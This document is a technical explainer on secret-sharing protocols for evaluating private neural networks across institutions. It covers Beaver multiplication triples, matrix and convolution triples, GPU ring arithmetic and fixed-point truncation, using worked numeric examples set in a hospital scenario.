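# Arithmetic and binary secret sharing for evaluating private neural networks between institutions

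## The task: computing a model's output without revealing the model

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the early 1980s with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. It stayed mostly theoretical for about twenty years. Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose implementation, appeared in 2004 and took over seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) estimate in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* that MPC has since become more than five orders of magnitude faster, which is fast enough to compute a neural network.

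Three hospitals might each train an image classifier, a network that takes a scan and returns a probability for each diagnosis, and want to test it on the other two hospitals' scans. They cannot share the scans, which are patient records. They cannot share the classifiers either, because the weights, the numbers set by training, are valuable, and an attacker who has them can sometimes work out whether a given patient's record was in the training set. *Trustworthy Privacy-preserving Hierarchical Ensemble and Federated Learning in Healthcare 4.0 with Blockchain* (Stephanie, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for this case, with a different network design at each hospital. If all three hospitals trusted an outside body, they could send it the scans and classifiers and get back only the probabilities. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) replaces that body with a protocol the hospitals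 run among themselves.

### Who does what, and what stays hidden

The model owner supplies the weights, and the data owner supplies the input. Computing parties carry out the protocol, and a receiver gets the output. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Secure multiparty computation* (2023), calls both owners "input parties", requires at least two computing parties, and allows one party to hold any number of roles. When hospital A tests its classifier on hospital B's scans, A owns the model, B owns the data, all three hospitals compute, and A may receive the probabilities.

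Different parties can also fill these roles. *Compact* (2023), a paper on activation functions, motivates its work with an example in which a national health institute owns the model, several hospitals run the computing servers, and a patient supplies the input and alone learns the result. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) have a pharmaceutical company send a secret candidate drug to two servers. The rules of the competition they entered made the weights public. This considerably reduces the computation, but it is not an option in the hospital example, where the weights are secret.

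In the hospitals' case, the weights, the scans and every intermediate value must stay secret. Intermediate values must be hidden because a data owner who saw the first layer's output for enough of its own inputs could solve a system of linear equations for that layer's weights.

The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is normally public. Mann, Weinert and colleagues list its secrecy as a possible goal in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, but note that protocols in which the parties communicate after every layer assume that everyone knows it. Each party has to know the dimensions of a matrix to multiply its piece of it. The number of inputs in a batch is visible too.

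MPC does not limit what a party can deduce from the agreed output it receives. ISO/IEC gives the example of computing the mean of two values. If one party holds 6 and learns that the mean is 8, it knows that the other party holds 10, no matter how secure the protocol is.

### One number, split two ways

The protocols here hide a value by splitting it into random-looking pieces called shares, one for each computing party. For example, the number 5 can be split between two parties using 8-bit arithmetic, in which results wrap around after 255, so 256 becomes 0. The owner of the 5 draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 201, and sends it to the first party. The second party gets 5 − 201 = −196, which wraps to 60. Adding the two shares gives 201 + 60 = 261, which wraps to 5. This method is called arithmetic sharing, and the numbers in the example come from Pentyala and colleagues.

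Binary sharing treats the same 5 as a row of bits, 00000101, and combines shares with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the owner again draws 201, or 11001001 in binary, the second share is 11001001 XOR 00000101 = 11001100, or 204.

The first party learns nothing from its share, 201, because the owner drew it at random, independently of the secret. The owner computed the second party's share, 60, from the secret, but it also reveals nothing, because every possible secret has exactly one first share that would have led to 60. A secret of 5 needs 201, a secret of 6 needs 202, and a secret of 100 needs 40. Each of these draws had a chance of 1 in 256, so the second party was equally likely to receive 60 whatever the secret was, and no amount of computing power can extract information about the secret from that share. The same argument applies to XOR.

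The owner needs fresh randomness for every value. If it used 201 twice, the second party could subtract its two shares and learn the difference between the secrets. The randomness must also be good. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework, CrypTen, that makes its shares with pseudorandom numbers, so secrecy there depends on the quality of the generator.

With three hospitals the owner draws two shares and computes the third.

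| Sharing of 5 | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Put together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 201 | 77 | 239 | sum 517, which wraps to 5 |
| Binary | 11001001 | 01001101 | 10000001 | XOR 00000101, which is 5 |

Hospitals A and B learn nothing about the value by pooling their shares, because C's share is effectively a random number to them. To rebuild the value, all three must exchange shares, which is called opening it. At the end of the computation, the parties open the output or send their shares of it to the receiver. Before then, they open a value only after masking it, which means combining it with a secret-shared random number that nobody knows.

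### The ring, negative numbers and fractions

Eight bits are too few for a neural network, so arithmetic sharing usually works with the integers modulo 2^ℓ for ℓ = 64. These integers form a ring in which sums and products wrap round at 2^64. A 64-bit processor already discards the overflow of an addition or multiplication, so a party can add two shares with one machine instruction.

Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the ring. Integers from 0 to 2^(ℓ−1) − 1 represent themselves, and an integer x from 2^(ℓ−1) upwards represents x − 2^ℓ. In the 8-bit ring, for example, −5 is stored as 251, or 11111011 in binary. This is two's complement, the usual way computers store signed integers. The top bit gives the sign, 1 for negative and 0 otherwise, and much of the overhead discussed later depends on this.

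Weights and pixel values are fractions, and secure computation on floating-point numbers is possible but inefficient. Most systems therefore use a fixed-point encoding, which multiplies the real number by 2^f and rounds to the nearest integer. Knott et al. and Pentyala et al. both use f = 16, a factor of 65,536. The number 1.5 becomes exactly 98,304, while 0.3 rounds to 19,661, which decodes to about 0.300003.

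The parties can add encoded numbers directly. For 1.5 + 0.25, they add 98,304 and 16,384 to get 114,688, the encoding of 1.75. Multiplying two encoded numbers includes the factor 2^16 twice, so the product must be divided by 2^16, an operation called rescaling or truncation. For 1.5 × 0.25, the integers multiply to 1,610,612,736, and dividing by 2^16 gives 24,576, the encoding of 0.375.

The ring must also be large enough to hold these extra bits. Before rescaling, a product has 32 fractional bits, which leaves room in a 64-bit ring for magnitudes up to 2^31, about two billion. A layer can add up thousands of products before it rescales. In a 32-bit ring with the same encoding, the fractional part would fill the whole word.

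### What the parties may do

A protocol's protection depends on how the parties are allowed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn the others' secrets from everything it sees, including its shares and the messages it receives. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. For example, if the second party above announces 61 instead of 60 when the two open their value, the first party reconstructs the wrong value, 6, and cannot detect the error. Protocols that protect against malicious parties add checks to catch such deviations, which require more computation and communication.

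Parties may also collude by pooling what they have seen. A protocol's threshold is the number of corrupted parties it can withstand. In *SoK*, a survey with measurements, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) use "honest majority" when fewer than half of the parties are corrupt and "dishonest majority" otherwise. With three hospitals, an honest majority allows at most one to be corrupt. CrypTen withstands collusion by all parties but one, provided that they are semi-honest. Two-server systems such as that of Pentyala and colleagues require that the servers not collude, since together they hold every share.

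Many protocols add a dealer, a party that hands out secret shares of random numbers with a useful relation between them and then takes no further part. The dealer never sees an input, but the other parties have to trust it. If it told one hospital which masks it had dealt, that hospital could remove them from every value opened during the computation.

### Counting the cost

The random material does not depend on the inputs, so a dealer or the parties themselves can prepare it in advance. Designers therefore split a protocol into a preprocessing phase, before the inputs are known, and an online phase, after. Mann and colleagues point out that the split helps most when the parties have a long-standing relationship and requests are occasional, because preprocessing can run in the idle time. When requests arrive steadily, there is no idle time, and the total time for both phases matters most.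 Published timings often cover only the online phase. For example, Pentyala and colleagues won a competition with a time under 10 milliseconds per prediction, but the competition did not time preprocessing.

Two quantities describe the communication. One is the number of bytes sent. The other is the number of rounds, where a round is one simultaneous exchange of messages for which everybody must wait before going on. Pentyala and colleagues estimate the online time as

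T ≈ T_comp + R · τ + S / BW,

where T_comp is the time for local computation, R the number of rounds, τ the network delay, S the number of bytes and BW the bandwidth. On a line of one gigabit per second a megabyte takes 8 milliseconds. Now suppose that two hospitals sit 20 milliseconds apart and their protocol needs 100 rounds. They wait two seconds even if the messages are nearly empty, and a faster line does not help them. In one machine room, with a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, the same 100 rounds take 10 milliseconds. A protocol that looks good in a laboratory can thus be a poor choice between institutions.

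The parties can put many values into one message, so a thousand independent operations of the same kind need no more rounds than a single one. Knott and colleagues could therefore process larger batches of texts without adding rounds.

### Long sums and single bits

A neuron takes inputs x₁, …, xₙ, computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b with its weights w and an offset b, and passes y through a non-linear function. The most common such function in image networks is ReLU, which returns y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. A fully connected layer computes this sum for many neurons at once as a matrix multiplication. A convolution slides a small set of weights across an image and computes the same sum at every position. Both are linear layers, and *SecONNds* (2025), which presents a system for private image classification, notes that linear layers hold almost all of a model's trained parameters.

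Between its linear layers, a network performs operations that depend on particular bits of a number. ReLU needs the sign of y, which is its top bit. Max pooling compares several values to keep the largest, and the sign of the difference between two values shows which is larger. Rescaling also works on particular bits, since it drops the lowest 16 bits of a number and keeps the rest.

Arithmetic sharing lets the parties add secrets without communicating. Suppose two parties, working modulo 256, hold 5 as the shares 201 and 60, and 7 as the shares 30 and 233. Each party adds its own two shares, which gives 231 and 37. Those add up to 268, or 12 modulo 256. Multiplying two secrets does take communication, and the next section explains how it works.

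A party cannot, however, determine the secret's sign from its own share. Suppose the first party holds 201. If the second holds 60, the secret is 5. If the second holds 50, the sum is 251, which stands for −5. The first party sees 201 in both cases. The sign depends on whether adding the two shares produces a carry from the lower bits into the top bit, and neither party can work that out alone.

With binary sharing, unlike arithmetic sharing, the parties can get shares of a number's sign without communicating, but they cannot add two shared numbers that way. If they hold 5 as 11001001 and 11001100, the top bits, 1 and 1, XOR to 0, so the number is not negative. If they hold −5 as 11001001 and 00110010, the top bits XOR to 1. Each party's top bit is therefore its share of the sign. Addition fails if each party simply adds its own shares. With 5 shared as 201 and 204 (the same shares as above,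 in decimal) and 7 as 30 and 25, the results are 231 and 229, which XOR to 2 instead of 12. A correct sum needs the carries, and the parties must communicate to compute them.

Linear layers account for most of the work on an ordinary computer, but under MPC the non-linear layers do. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) identifies them as the main source of overhead in private inference. Knott and colleagues ran a speech recogniser with 13 convolutional layers under MPC and attributed most of the slowdown to the ReLUs, each of which required converting from arithmetic to binary sharing and back.

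As a first guideline, De Viti and colleagues recommend arithmetic sharing for sums of products and binary sharing for comparisons. Their measurements fully support the first half. Arithmetic protocols performed best on inner products and matrix multiplication under every assumption about the parties' behaviour. Support for the second half is weaker. Setting aside garbled circuits, a separate technique with low delay and very heavy traffic, the best protocols that keep their data in a ring beat the binary ones at comparisons or came close. These ring protocols still convert numbers to shared bits to compare them, and De Viti and colleagues attribute their speed to fast machine arithmetic and newer ways of doing that conversion.

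## Arithmetic sharing: sums, products and linear layers

A linear layer needs only additions and multiplications. Under arithmetic sharing, the parties need to exchange messages only to multiply two secrets, and they can do all of a layer's multiplications in one round.

### Sums and public constants

To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares of them, which works because the order of the additions does not matter. The parties can also multiply a secret x, held as x₁ and x₂, by a public constant k without exchanging messages. Each party multiplies its own share by k, and kx₁ + kx₂ = k(x₁ + x₂) = kx. To add a public constant, only one party adds it to its share, because it would count twice if both did.

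Pentyala and colleagues compute 3x + 2 for the secret 5, which their two servers hold as 201 and 60 modulo 256. The first server gets 3 · 201 + 2 = 605, which wraps to 93. The second gets 3 · 60 = 180. The results add up to 273, which wraps to 17, which equals 3 · 5 + 2.

Any combination of these steps also needs no messages. If a layer's weight matrix W is public, each party multiplies W by its own share of the input vector, and the two results are shares of the layer's output. A network with public weights therefore needs messages only for its non-linear operations. Even when the weights are secret, some operations need no multiplication of secrets. Residual networks add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and average pooling multiplies a sum by a public constant. Pentyala and colleagues tried average pooling for this reason. They kept max pooling because it was more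 accurate, although it takes 21 of their model's 37 rounds.

Partial sums in a long sum may wrap around the ring any number of times without causing an error, as long as the final result fits in the ring's range.

### One product, step by step

When the weights are secret, as they are for the hospitals, the parties have to multiply one secret by another. Take a weight of 1.5 and an input of 2.25, in the ring of integers modulo 256 with two fractional bits. The encoding multiplies by 4, so the weight becomes x = 6 and the input y = 9. Two parties hold 6 as 200 and 62, and 9 as 77 and 188. The product they want is

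(200 + 62)(77 + 188) = 200 · 77 + 62 · 188 + 200 · 188 + 62 · 77.

The first party can compute 200 · 77, which wraps to 40, and the second can compute 62 · 188, which wraps to 136. The sum is 176, but the answer should be 54. The difference comes from the last two terms, which neither party can compute alone because each term multiplies one party's share by the other's.

The usual solution comes from *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992). The parties multiply two random numbers in advance and later correct the result. Before the inputs arrive, they obtain shares of a multiplication triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c = ab. The shares come from a dealer or from a protocol the parties run themselves. To multiply x by y, the parties then do the following.

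1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. This gives shares of ε = x − a and δ = y − b.
2. The parties open ε and δ.
3. Each party computes its share of z = c + εb + δa + εδ.

Step 3 needs no messages. Since ε and δ are now public, εb and δa are secrets times public constants, and one party adds the public number εδ to its share. The formula gives the right product because x = a + ε and y = b + δ, so

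xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = ab + εb + δa + εδ,

and ab is c. With the triple a = 100, b = 50 and c = 136 (5,000 wraps to 136), the example looks like this.

| Quantity | Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the weight | 6 | 200 | 62 |
| y, the input | 9 | 77 | 188 |
| a | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| b | 50 | 240 | 66 |
| c | 136 | 11 | 125 |
| ε = x − a | 162 | 170 | 248 |
| δ = y − b | 215 | 93 | 122 |
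| z = xy | 54 | 43 | 11 |

The first party computes 11 + 162 · 240 + 215 · 30 + 162 · 215. Modulo 256 the four terms are 11, 224, 50 and 14, which add up to 299 and wrap to 43. The second party computes 125 + 162 · 66 + 215 · 70. Modulo 256 the three terms are 125, 196 and 202, which add up to 523 and wrap to 11. The shares 43 and 11 add up to 54. The product of two numbers with two fractional bits each has four fractional bits, so 54 stands for 54/16 = 3.375, which is 1.5 × 2.25. The parties have to rescale the product before the next multiplication, which the next section covers.

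Even small products can overflow in the toy ring. The encoding of 3 is 12, and 12 · 12 = 144 lies in the upper half of the ring, where it represents −112. The parties would therefore get −7 instead of 9 for 3 · 3, and they would not notice the error because none of them sees the value.

### Why the opened numbers reveal nothing

Both parties now know that ε = 162. Opening ε is safe for the same reason that holding a single share is safe. Neither party knows a, and every value of a was equally likely, so ε was equally likely to be 162 whatever the weight was. The same is true of δ and b. The shares sent during the opening are also safe. The first party sends 170, its share of x minus its share of a, and the second party knows neither of those shares.

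A mask, like the randomness in a share, can safely hide only one value. If the parties masked a second weight, 2.0, with the same a = 100, they would open 8 − 100, which wraps to 164, and everyone could see that the encoded weights differ by 2, or 0.5 after decoding. *FuseFSS* (2026), a paper on running language models under MPC, rules out shared masks for this reason and treats all preprocessing material as single-use. Beaver called the stock of prepared products a "one-time table", after the one-time pad, a random key that must be used for only one message.

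### The cost of a product

Each party can send its shares of ε and δ together, so a product between two parties takes one round and 2ℓ bits per party, or 16 bytes for ℓ = 64. With three hospitals, the traffic per hospital doubles if each sends its shares directly to the other two. Squaring a secret x takes less communication. Knott and colleagues use a pair (a, a²), open only ε = x − a, and compute x² = a² + 2εa + ε².

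Beaver's aim was to save rounds. In the protocols of the time, multiplying two secrets meant sharing new values, proving that they were correct, and reconstructing, which took several rounds. With S rounds to share the inputs, M rounds per multiplication and D multiplications that depend on one another in sequence (additions do not count), the total was S + DM + 1. Beaver's method moves the multi-round multiplications to the preprocessing phase, where the parties can do all of them in parallel, which reduces the total to S + M + D. If M is 10 and D is 50, that is about 60 rounds instead of about 500.

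Beaver worked in a finite field, used points on a random polynomial as shares, and wanted protection against malicious parties. The triple does not depend on any of these choices. The derivation above only requires multiplying out brackets, and the secrecy argument only requires that subtracting a uniformly random number from any value gives a uniformly random number. Both work in the ring modulo 2^64.

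### Matrix triples

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and applying it to one input vector takes a million products. With a separate triple for each product, the parties would open two million numbers. Many of these openings are redundant, because each input value takes part in 1,000 products and the parties would open it 1,000 times, each time under a different mask.

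Mohassel and Zhang (2017), in *SecureML*, a system for training models between two servers, instead apply the triple to whole matrices. To multiply a secret m×n matrix X by a secret n×p matrix Y, the parties use shares of a random m×n matrix U, a random n×p matrix V, and their product Z = UV. They open E = X − U and F = Y − V and compute

XY = Z + EV + UF + EF.

The formula is the same as before, except that the order of the factors now matters. The parties open mn + np numbers. With separate triples they would open 2mnp, two for each of the mnp products. Each entry of X has one mask, although it takes part in p products. This is safe because the parties open each masked entry only once, and the later steps use numbers that are already public.

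For the 1,000×1,000 layer and one input vector, a matrix triple cuts the number of openings by only about half, from 2,000,000 to 1,001,000. The reduction grows with the number of vectors the parties process together. For 100 input vectors, separate triples would need 200 million openings, while a matrix triple needs 1.1 million.

Local work also grows, because each party computes two matrix products where an ordinary program computes one. The first party can include EF without a third matrix product, since EV₁ + EF = E(V₁ + F), where V₁ is its share of V. Mohassel and Zhang therefore put each server's online computation at about twice that of training on unprotected data.

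Convolutions have their own triple. Knott and colleagues point out that the derivation holds for any operation f that is linear in each of its two arguments, provided that c = f(a, b). A convolution can also be rewritten as a matrix product by copying every window of the image that the filter covers into a row of a matrix. Pentyala and colleagues do this, and with their public weights it requires no messages. With secret weights it would be wasteful, because a 3×3 filter covers most pixels nine times and the parties would open them each time.

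For example, an early layer of ResNet-18, a common image network, has 64 input and 64 output channels, 3×3 filters, and images of 56×56 positions, so it has 36,864 weights and 200,704 input values. Each output is a sum of 576 products. With a separate triple for each product, the parties would open about 231 million numbers, or 1.85 gigabytes per party. A matrix triple reduces this to about 1.8 million numbers, and a convolution triple reduces it to 237,568, or 1.9 megabytes.

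### Weights that stay the same

A hospital that tests its classifier on a thousand scans uses the same weights each time. If the parties always mask the weight matrix W with the same U, then E = W − U does not change, so they need to open it only once. For each later input x, they need only a fresh random vector V and shares of UV, and they open only F = x − V.

For the 1,000×1,000 layer, the first query requires 1,001,000 openings, or about 8 megabytes per party, and each later query requires 1,000 openings, or 8 kilobytes. At one gigabit per second, sending 8 megabytes takes 64 milliseconds and sending 8 kilobytes takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Between hospitals with a network delay of 20 milliseconds, each later query therefore takes little more than that delay for this layer.

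| Numbers each party opens | Separate triples | One triple for the layer | Weights already open under their mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000×1,000 layer, one input | 2,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Same layer, 100 inputs | 200,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
| ResNet-18 convolution, one image | 231,211,008 | 237,568 | 200,704 |

Mohassel and Zhang used this trick for training data, which the servers read again in every pass while the weights change. The servers masked the data matrix, opened the masked matrix once, and reused it throughout training. By their formula, training a linear model with 784 features for three passes in batches of 128 examples takes less than 3 percent more traffic than opening the masked matrix once. In inference, the servers can mask and open the weights once instead, since the weights stay fixed while the data change.

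The convolution in the table gains very little, because it has far more input values than weights. In measurements by Knott and colleagues, larger batches, which share one opening of the weights, reduced the traffic per text for a text classifier but not the traffic per image for their image networks.

Reusing the mask U means that whoever makes the triples must keep it, or be able to regenerate it, for as long as the model is in service, because every new UV depends on it. Every computing party knows E, so a party that obtained U could add the two and recover the weights. If a hospital retrains its classifier, it needs a new U, because opening the new weights under the old mask would show everyone exactly how much each weight had changed.

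The trick does not help when both factors depend on the input, as in the attention step of transformers, the networks behind language models, which multiplies two matrices computed from the text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, these products take about 197,000 openings per layer for a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 1.6 megabytes per party. The parties have to repeat these openings for every text.

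### Embedding tables

A language model starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, from a large table. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns. An ordinary program reads the row it needs. Under MPC, a computing party can't fetch that row even from its own share of the table, because the row number identifies the token and no party may learn it.

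The parties therefore have to use the whole table. The data owner writes each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and shares it among the parties. The parties multiply this vector by the table, which selects the right row while using every row equally. For one GPT-2 token, this takes 38.6 million multiplications, whereas an ordinary lookup reads 768 numbers.

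The matrix triple determines the traffic. Opening the masked table takes 38.6 million numbers, about 309 megabytes, but happens only once. Each token then requires 50,257 openings, or 0.4 megabytes. A clinical note of 500 tokens would add about 200 megabytes per party before the first layer after the lookup, which takes 1.6 seconds on a gigabit line.

Knott and colleagues used a table with ten times as many rows, though less than half as many numbers, in a model that classifies restaurant and shop reviews. The table covers 519,820 words and has 32 columns. The model adds up the embeddings of all the words in a review, so a single vector of word counts represents a review of any length. Even so, the embedding layer caused most of the computational overhead. Systems that use homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers, have the same problem. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted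 Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) notes that the lookup can account for most of the overhead before the model reaches its usual layers.

The lookup takes less work when the embedding table is public or the vocabulary is small. With a public table, the product is a multiplication by public constants. Pentyala and colleagues had a public table and a small vocabulary, since they represented each drug as a string of 85 characters from an alphabet of 65 symbols. The embedding still accounted for more than a quarter of the multiplications on secret data, though all those in the embedding were local.

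The other is to let the data owner look up its own tokens and share the resulting embeddings, which take 768 numbers per token. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) notes that most systems for private transformers assume the embedding has already happened, and objects because the table belongs to the model. This matters a great deal between hospitals because the data owner would need a copy of the table, which in the smallest GPT-2 makes up nearly a third of the 124 million parameters. Timings that leave out the embedding therefore either omit part of the private computation or apply only when the model owner is willing to give away part of the model.

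### Exact ring arithmetic on a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs) compute linear layers quickly because they can multiply large matrices in parallel. But their libraries multiply matrices of floating-point numbers or small integers, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has no GPU matrix product for 64-bit integers. Converting the shares to 64-bit floating-point numbers does not work, because these keep only the leading 53 bits of a value and round off the rest. A product in the ring consists of the lowest 64 bits of a result that can be up to 128 bits long, so the rounding would destroy bits that the parties need.

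Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021), in *CRYPTGPU*, a system for three servers, solve this with a form of long multiplication. CrypTen uses the same method. They split each 64-bit number into four pieces of 16 bits,

a = a₀ + 2^16 · a₁ + 2^32 · a₂ + 2^48 · a₃,

and do the same for b. Multiplying out gives 16 products aᵢbⱼ, each with a factor of 2^(16(i+j)). If i + j is 4 or more, this factor is a multiple of 2^64 and the term vanishes in the ring. Ten products remain. For matrices, each of the ten is a floating-point matrix product that the GPU's libraries can compute, and the GPU then shifts and adds the results with ordinary integer instructions.

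The product 200 · 77 from the worked example shows this on a small scale, with 4-bit pieces in the ring modulo 256. The factors split into 200 = 12 · 16 + 8 and 77 = 4 · 16 + 13. The product of the low pieces is 8 · 13 = 104, and the cross terms add 16 · (12 · 13 + 8 · 4) = 3,008. The remaining term, 256 · 12 · 4, is a multiple of 256 and drops out. The sum is 3,112, which is 40 modulo 256, the same result as before.

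The method is exact as long as every intermediate sum fits in the floating-point format. A product of two 16-bit pieces is below 2^32, and 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every integer up to 2^53, so a matrix product can add 2^21 terms, about two million, without error. This is enough for the layers of ordinary networks.

Three pieces of 22 bits would need only six products, and CrypTen uses them when it can. But a product of two such pieces can take up 44 bits, which leaves room to sum only a few hundred terms. Tan and colleagues warn that sums of 256 terms can already exceed the precision they rely on. The ResNet-18 layer above, with 576 products per output, has too many terms for this method. Pentyala and colleagues offer the option of using eight pieces of 8 bits, because recent GPUs have special units for multiplying 8-bit integers. This takes 36 products instead of ten, but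 each is much faster.

Ten products take less than ten times as long as one because the GPU can compute them in parallel. Tan and colleagues measured an overhead, relative to a single convolution of the same size, of about 2 times for 64×64 inputs and about 9 times for 224×224 inputs. Their convolution on secret-shared data still ran more than 150 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. The pieces also use more memory, which limited the batch size in training but had little effect on inference.

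Delphi, an earlier two-party system, runs its convolutions directly in floating point without the splitting. According to Tan and colleagues, this works because Delphi uses a 32-bit ring and treats the weights as public, so each product combines one random-looking share with one small number. When the weights are secret, both factors are random-looking and can take any value in the ring.

### What the parties cannot read from their shares

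After a linear layer, each party holds one additive share of every output. The next step is usually a ReLU, which needs the output's sign. The sign bit depends on the carry from adding the two shares' lower bits, which neither party can compute alone. Every other bit except the lowest also depends on such a carry.

Unlike the higher bits, the lowest bit of a sum receives no carry, so it is the XOR of the two numbers' lowest bits. The lowest bits of the parties' shares are therefore already a binary sharing of the secret's lowest bit. The parties exchange no messages to get this sharing, and neither learns the bit itself.

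The shares of the product above, 43 and 11, show how quickly this breaks down.

| | Binary |
|---|---|
| First party's share, 43 | 00101011 |
| Second party's share, 11 | 00001011 |
| XOR of the two shares | 00100000 |
| The secret, 54 | 00110110 |

The lowest bits, 1 and 1, XOR to 0, which matches the lowest bit of 54. The next bits are also 1 and 1 and XOR to 0, but the second-lowest bit of 54 is 1 because the lowest bits produced a carry. In a 64-bit number, a carry into the top bit can come from any of the 63 positions below it.

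Carries also cause errors when the parties drop the extra fractional bits of a product. To go from four fractional bits to two, they would divide 54 by 4, which gives 13.5. If each party divides its own share and rounds down, the results are 10 and 2, which sum to 12.

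## Rescaling fixed-point products on arithmetic shares

Because a product has 2f fractional bits, the parties have to rescale, or divide by 2^f, after every linear layer. Otherwise, the outputs of the next layer would have 3f fractional bits and those of the layer after that 4f, which would fill the 64-bit ring when f = 16. The parties rescale each neuron's sum rather than each product, so the ResNet-18 convolution from the last section needs about 116 million products but only 200,704 rescalings.

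An ordinary processor divides by 2^f by shifting the number f bits to the right. With arithmetic sharing, no party has the number, and shifting each share separately gives the wrong result whenever the sum of the shares wraps around the ring.

### Each party shifts its own share

The worked example split the product 54 into shares 43 and 11, and dividing each by 4 gave a total of 12, close to the exact 13.5. Most sharings of 54 give a much larger error. For example, the shares 143 and 167 become 35 and 41, which add up to 76. The original shares sum to 310, or 54 + 256. The extra 256 disappears in the ring, but dividing the shares by 4 first turns it into 64, which stays in the result.

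When the secret is a small positive number in a large ring, the shares almost always wrap, adding up to the secret plus 2^ℓ. Mohassel and Zhang use this to let two parties rescale without exchanging messages.

1. The first party divides its share by 2^f and rounds down.
2. The second party subtracts its share from 2^ℓ, divides the result by 2^f, rounds down, and subtracts that from 2^ℓ.

The second party in effect treats its share as a negative number, which cancels the expected wrap before the division. If the shares are 143 and 167, the first party gets 35. The second computes 256 − 167 = 89, divides to get 22, and keeps 256 − 22 = 234. The new shares add up to 269, which wraps to 13.

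| Shares of 54 | Their ordinary sum | Shares after rescaling | Result | Decoded (exact: 3.375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 and 167 | 310 | 35 and 234 | 13 | 3.25 |
| 144 and 166 | 310 | 36 and 234 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 43 and 11 | 54 | 10 and 195 | 205 | −12.75 |

Results of 13 and 14 are both acceptable. The method, called probabilistic or stochastic truncation, rounds up with a probability equal to the fraction it drops. That fraction is one half here, so the average over all sharings that don't fail is 13.5. With f = 16, an error of one unit is about 0.000015.

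The result of 205 is a gross failure. The shares 43 and 11 add up to 54 without wrapping, so the second party cancels a wrap that never happened, and the answer is off by 64. In a 64-bit ring with f = 16, the same mistake shifts the decoded value by 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. A positive value becomes a large negative one, which a ReLU then sets to 0. If the value was negative, it becomes a large positive one that passes through the ReLU and dominates the sums it enters in the next layer.

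### The chance of a gross failure

Mohassel and Zhang prove that for a value of magnitude at most 2^k, with k < ℓ − 1, the result is within one unit of the correct one except with probability at most 2^(k+1−ℓ). They write the shares as x + r and −r for a random r, and show that the method works whenever r lies between 2^k and 2^ℓ − 2^k. The values outside this range, at the two ends of the ring, make up a fraction 2·2^k/2^ℓ of it, which gives the bound. For any given x, only values of r at one end can cause a large error (the upper end if x is positive, the lower if it is negative), so the actual probability of a large error is |x|/2^ℓ. For x = 54 in the 8-bit ring, this is 54/256.

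With 64-bit shares and products below 2^32, the bound is 2^−31 per rescaling, or one in 2.1 billion. Over ten million rescalings, roughly the number needed for fifty layers like the ResNet-18 convolution, the chance of at least one gross failure is at most 0.47 percent. A hospital running a thousand scans through such a network should expect gross failures in at most about five of them.

However, with f = 16 a product has 32 fractional bits, so a product below 2^32 represents a value below 1. If the layer outputs can reach 16, k rises to 36 and the bound over ten million rescalings to 7.5 percent. The bound doubles when the range of the outputs doubles, and it quadruples with each additional fractional bit.

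Mohassel and Zhang's example is a training run with 912,000 rescalings. Their bound on the chance that any of them fails is about 1 in 2,400, slightly more than the 2^−12 they state. They argue that a failure would spoil only one feature of one training example, which a sound training procedure should tolerate. This is less reassuring for inference, where a failure spoils one patient's result and nobody can detect it from the shares.

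### Three or more parties

The local method requires the parties to know in advance how many times the shares wrap, but three shares of a small positive number wrap once about half the time and twice the other half. For example, with shares modulo 256 and a divisor of 4, the third party can cancel one wrap by subtracting 64 from its result. The shares 100, 90 and 120 of 54 wrap once and give 25 + 22 − 34 = 13, which is correct after rounding down. The shares 200, 150 and 216 of 54 wrap twice and give 50 + 37 − 10 = 77, which is too large by 64.

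Many three-party systems avoid this by going back to two addends. *Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025) surveys these methods and adds its own. In the protocol it builds on, one party knows a random mask, and the other two both know the secret plus that mask. Each side shifts the addend it knows and shares the result with the others. On its own, this step takes one ring element of preprocessing and no online messages, while ABY3, an earlier three-party system, needs one online round. The guarantee is weaker, because the party with the mask and either of the others could recover the secret together.

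CrypTen keeps the purely additive sharing, which protects each party even if all the others collude, and counts the wraps. A dealer supplies shares of a random number r, together with shares of the number of times that r's own shares wrap. Each party adds its shares of x and r and notes whether its own addition wrapped. The parties then open x + r and count the wraps in that sum, which everybody can see. As long as x + r itself stays within the ring,

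wraps of x = wraps of (x + r) + wraps the parties noted − wraps of r.

The shares of x are again 200, 150 and 216, and r = 100 is shared as 30, 90 and 236, which wraps once. Adding the two sets of shares gives the parties 230, 240 and 196, and only the third party notes a wrap. The opened shares add up to 666, which is 154 plus two wraps, so the shares of x wrap 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 times. Dividing the shares of x by 4 locally gives 50 + 37 + 54 = 141, and subtracting 2 · 64 leaves 13.

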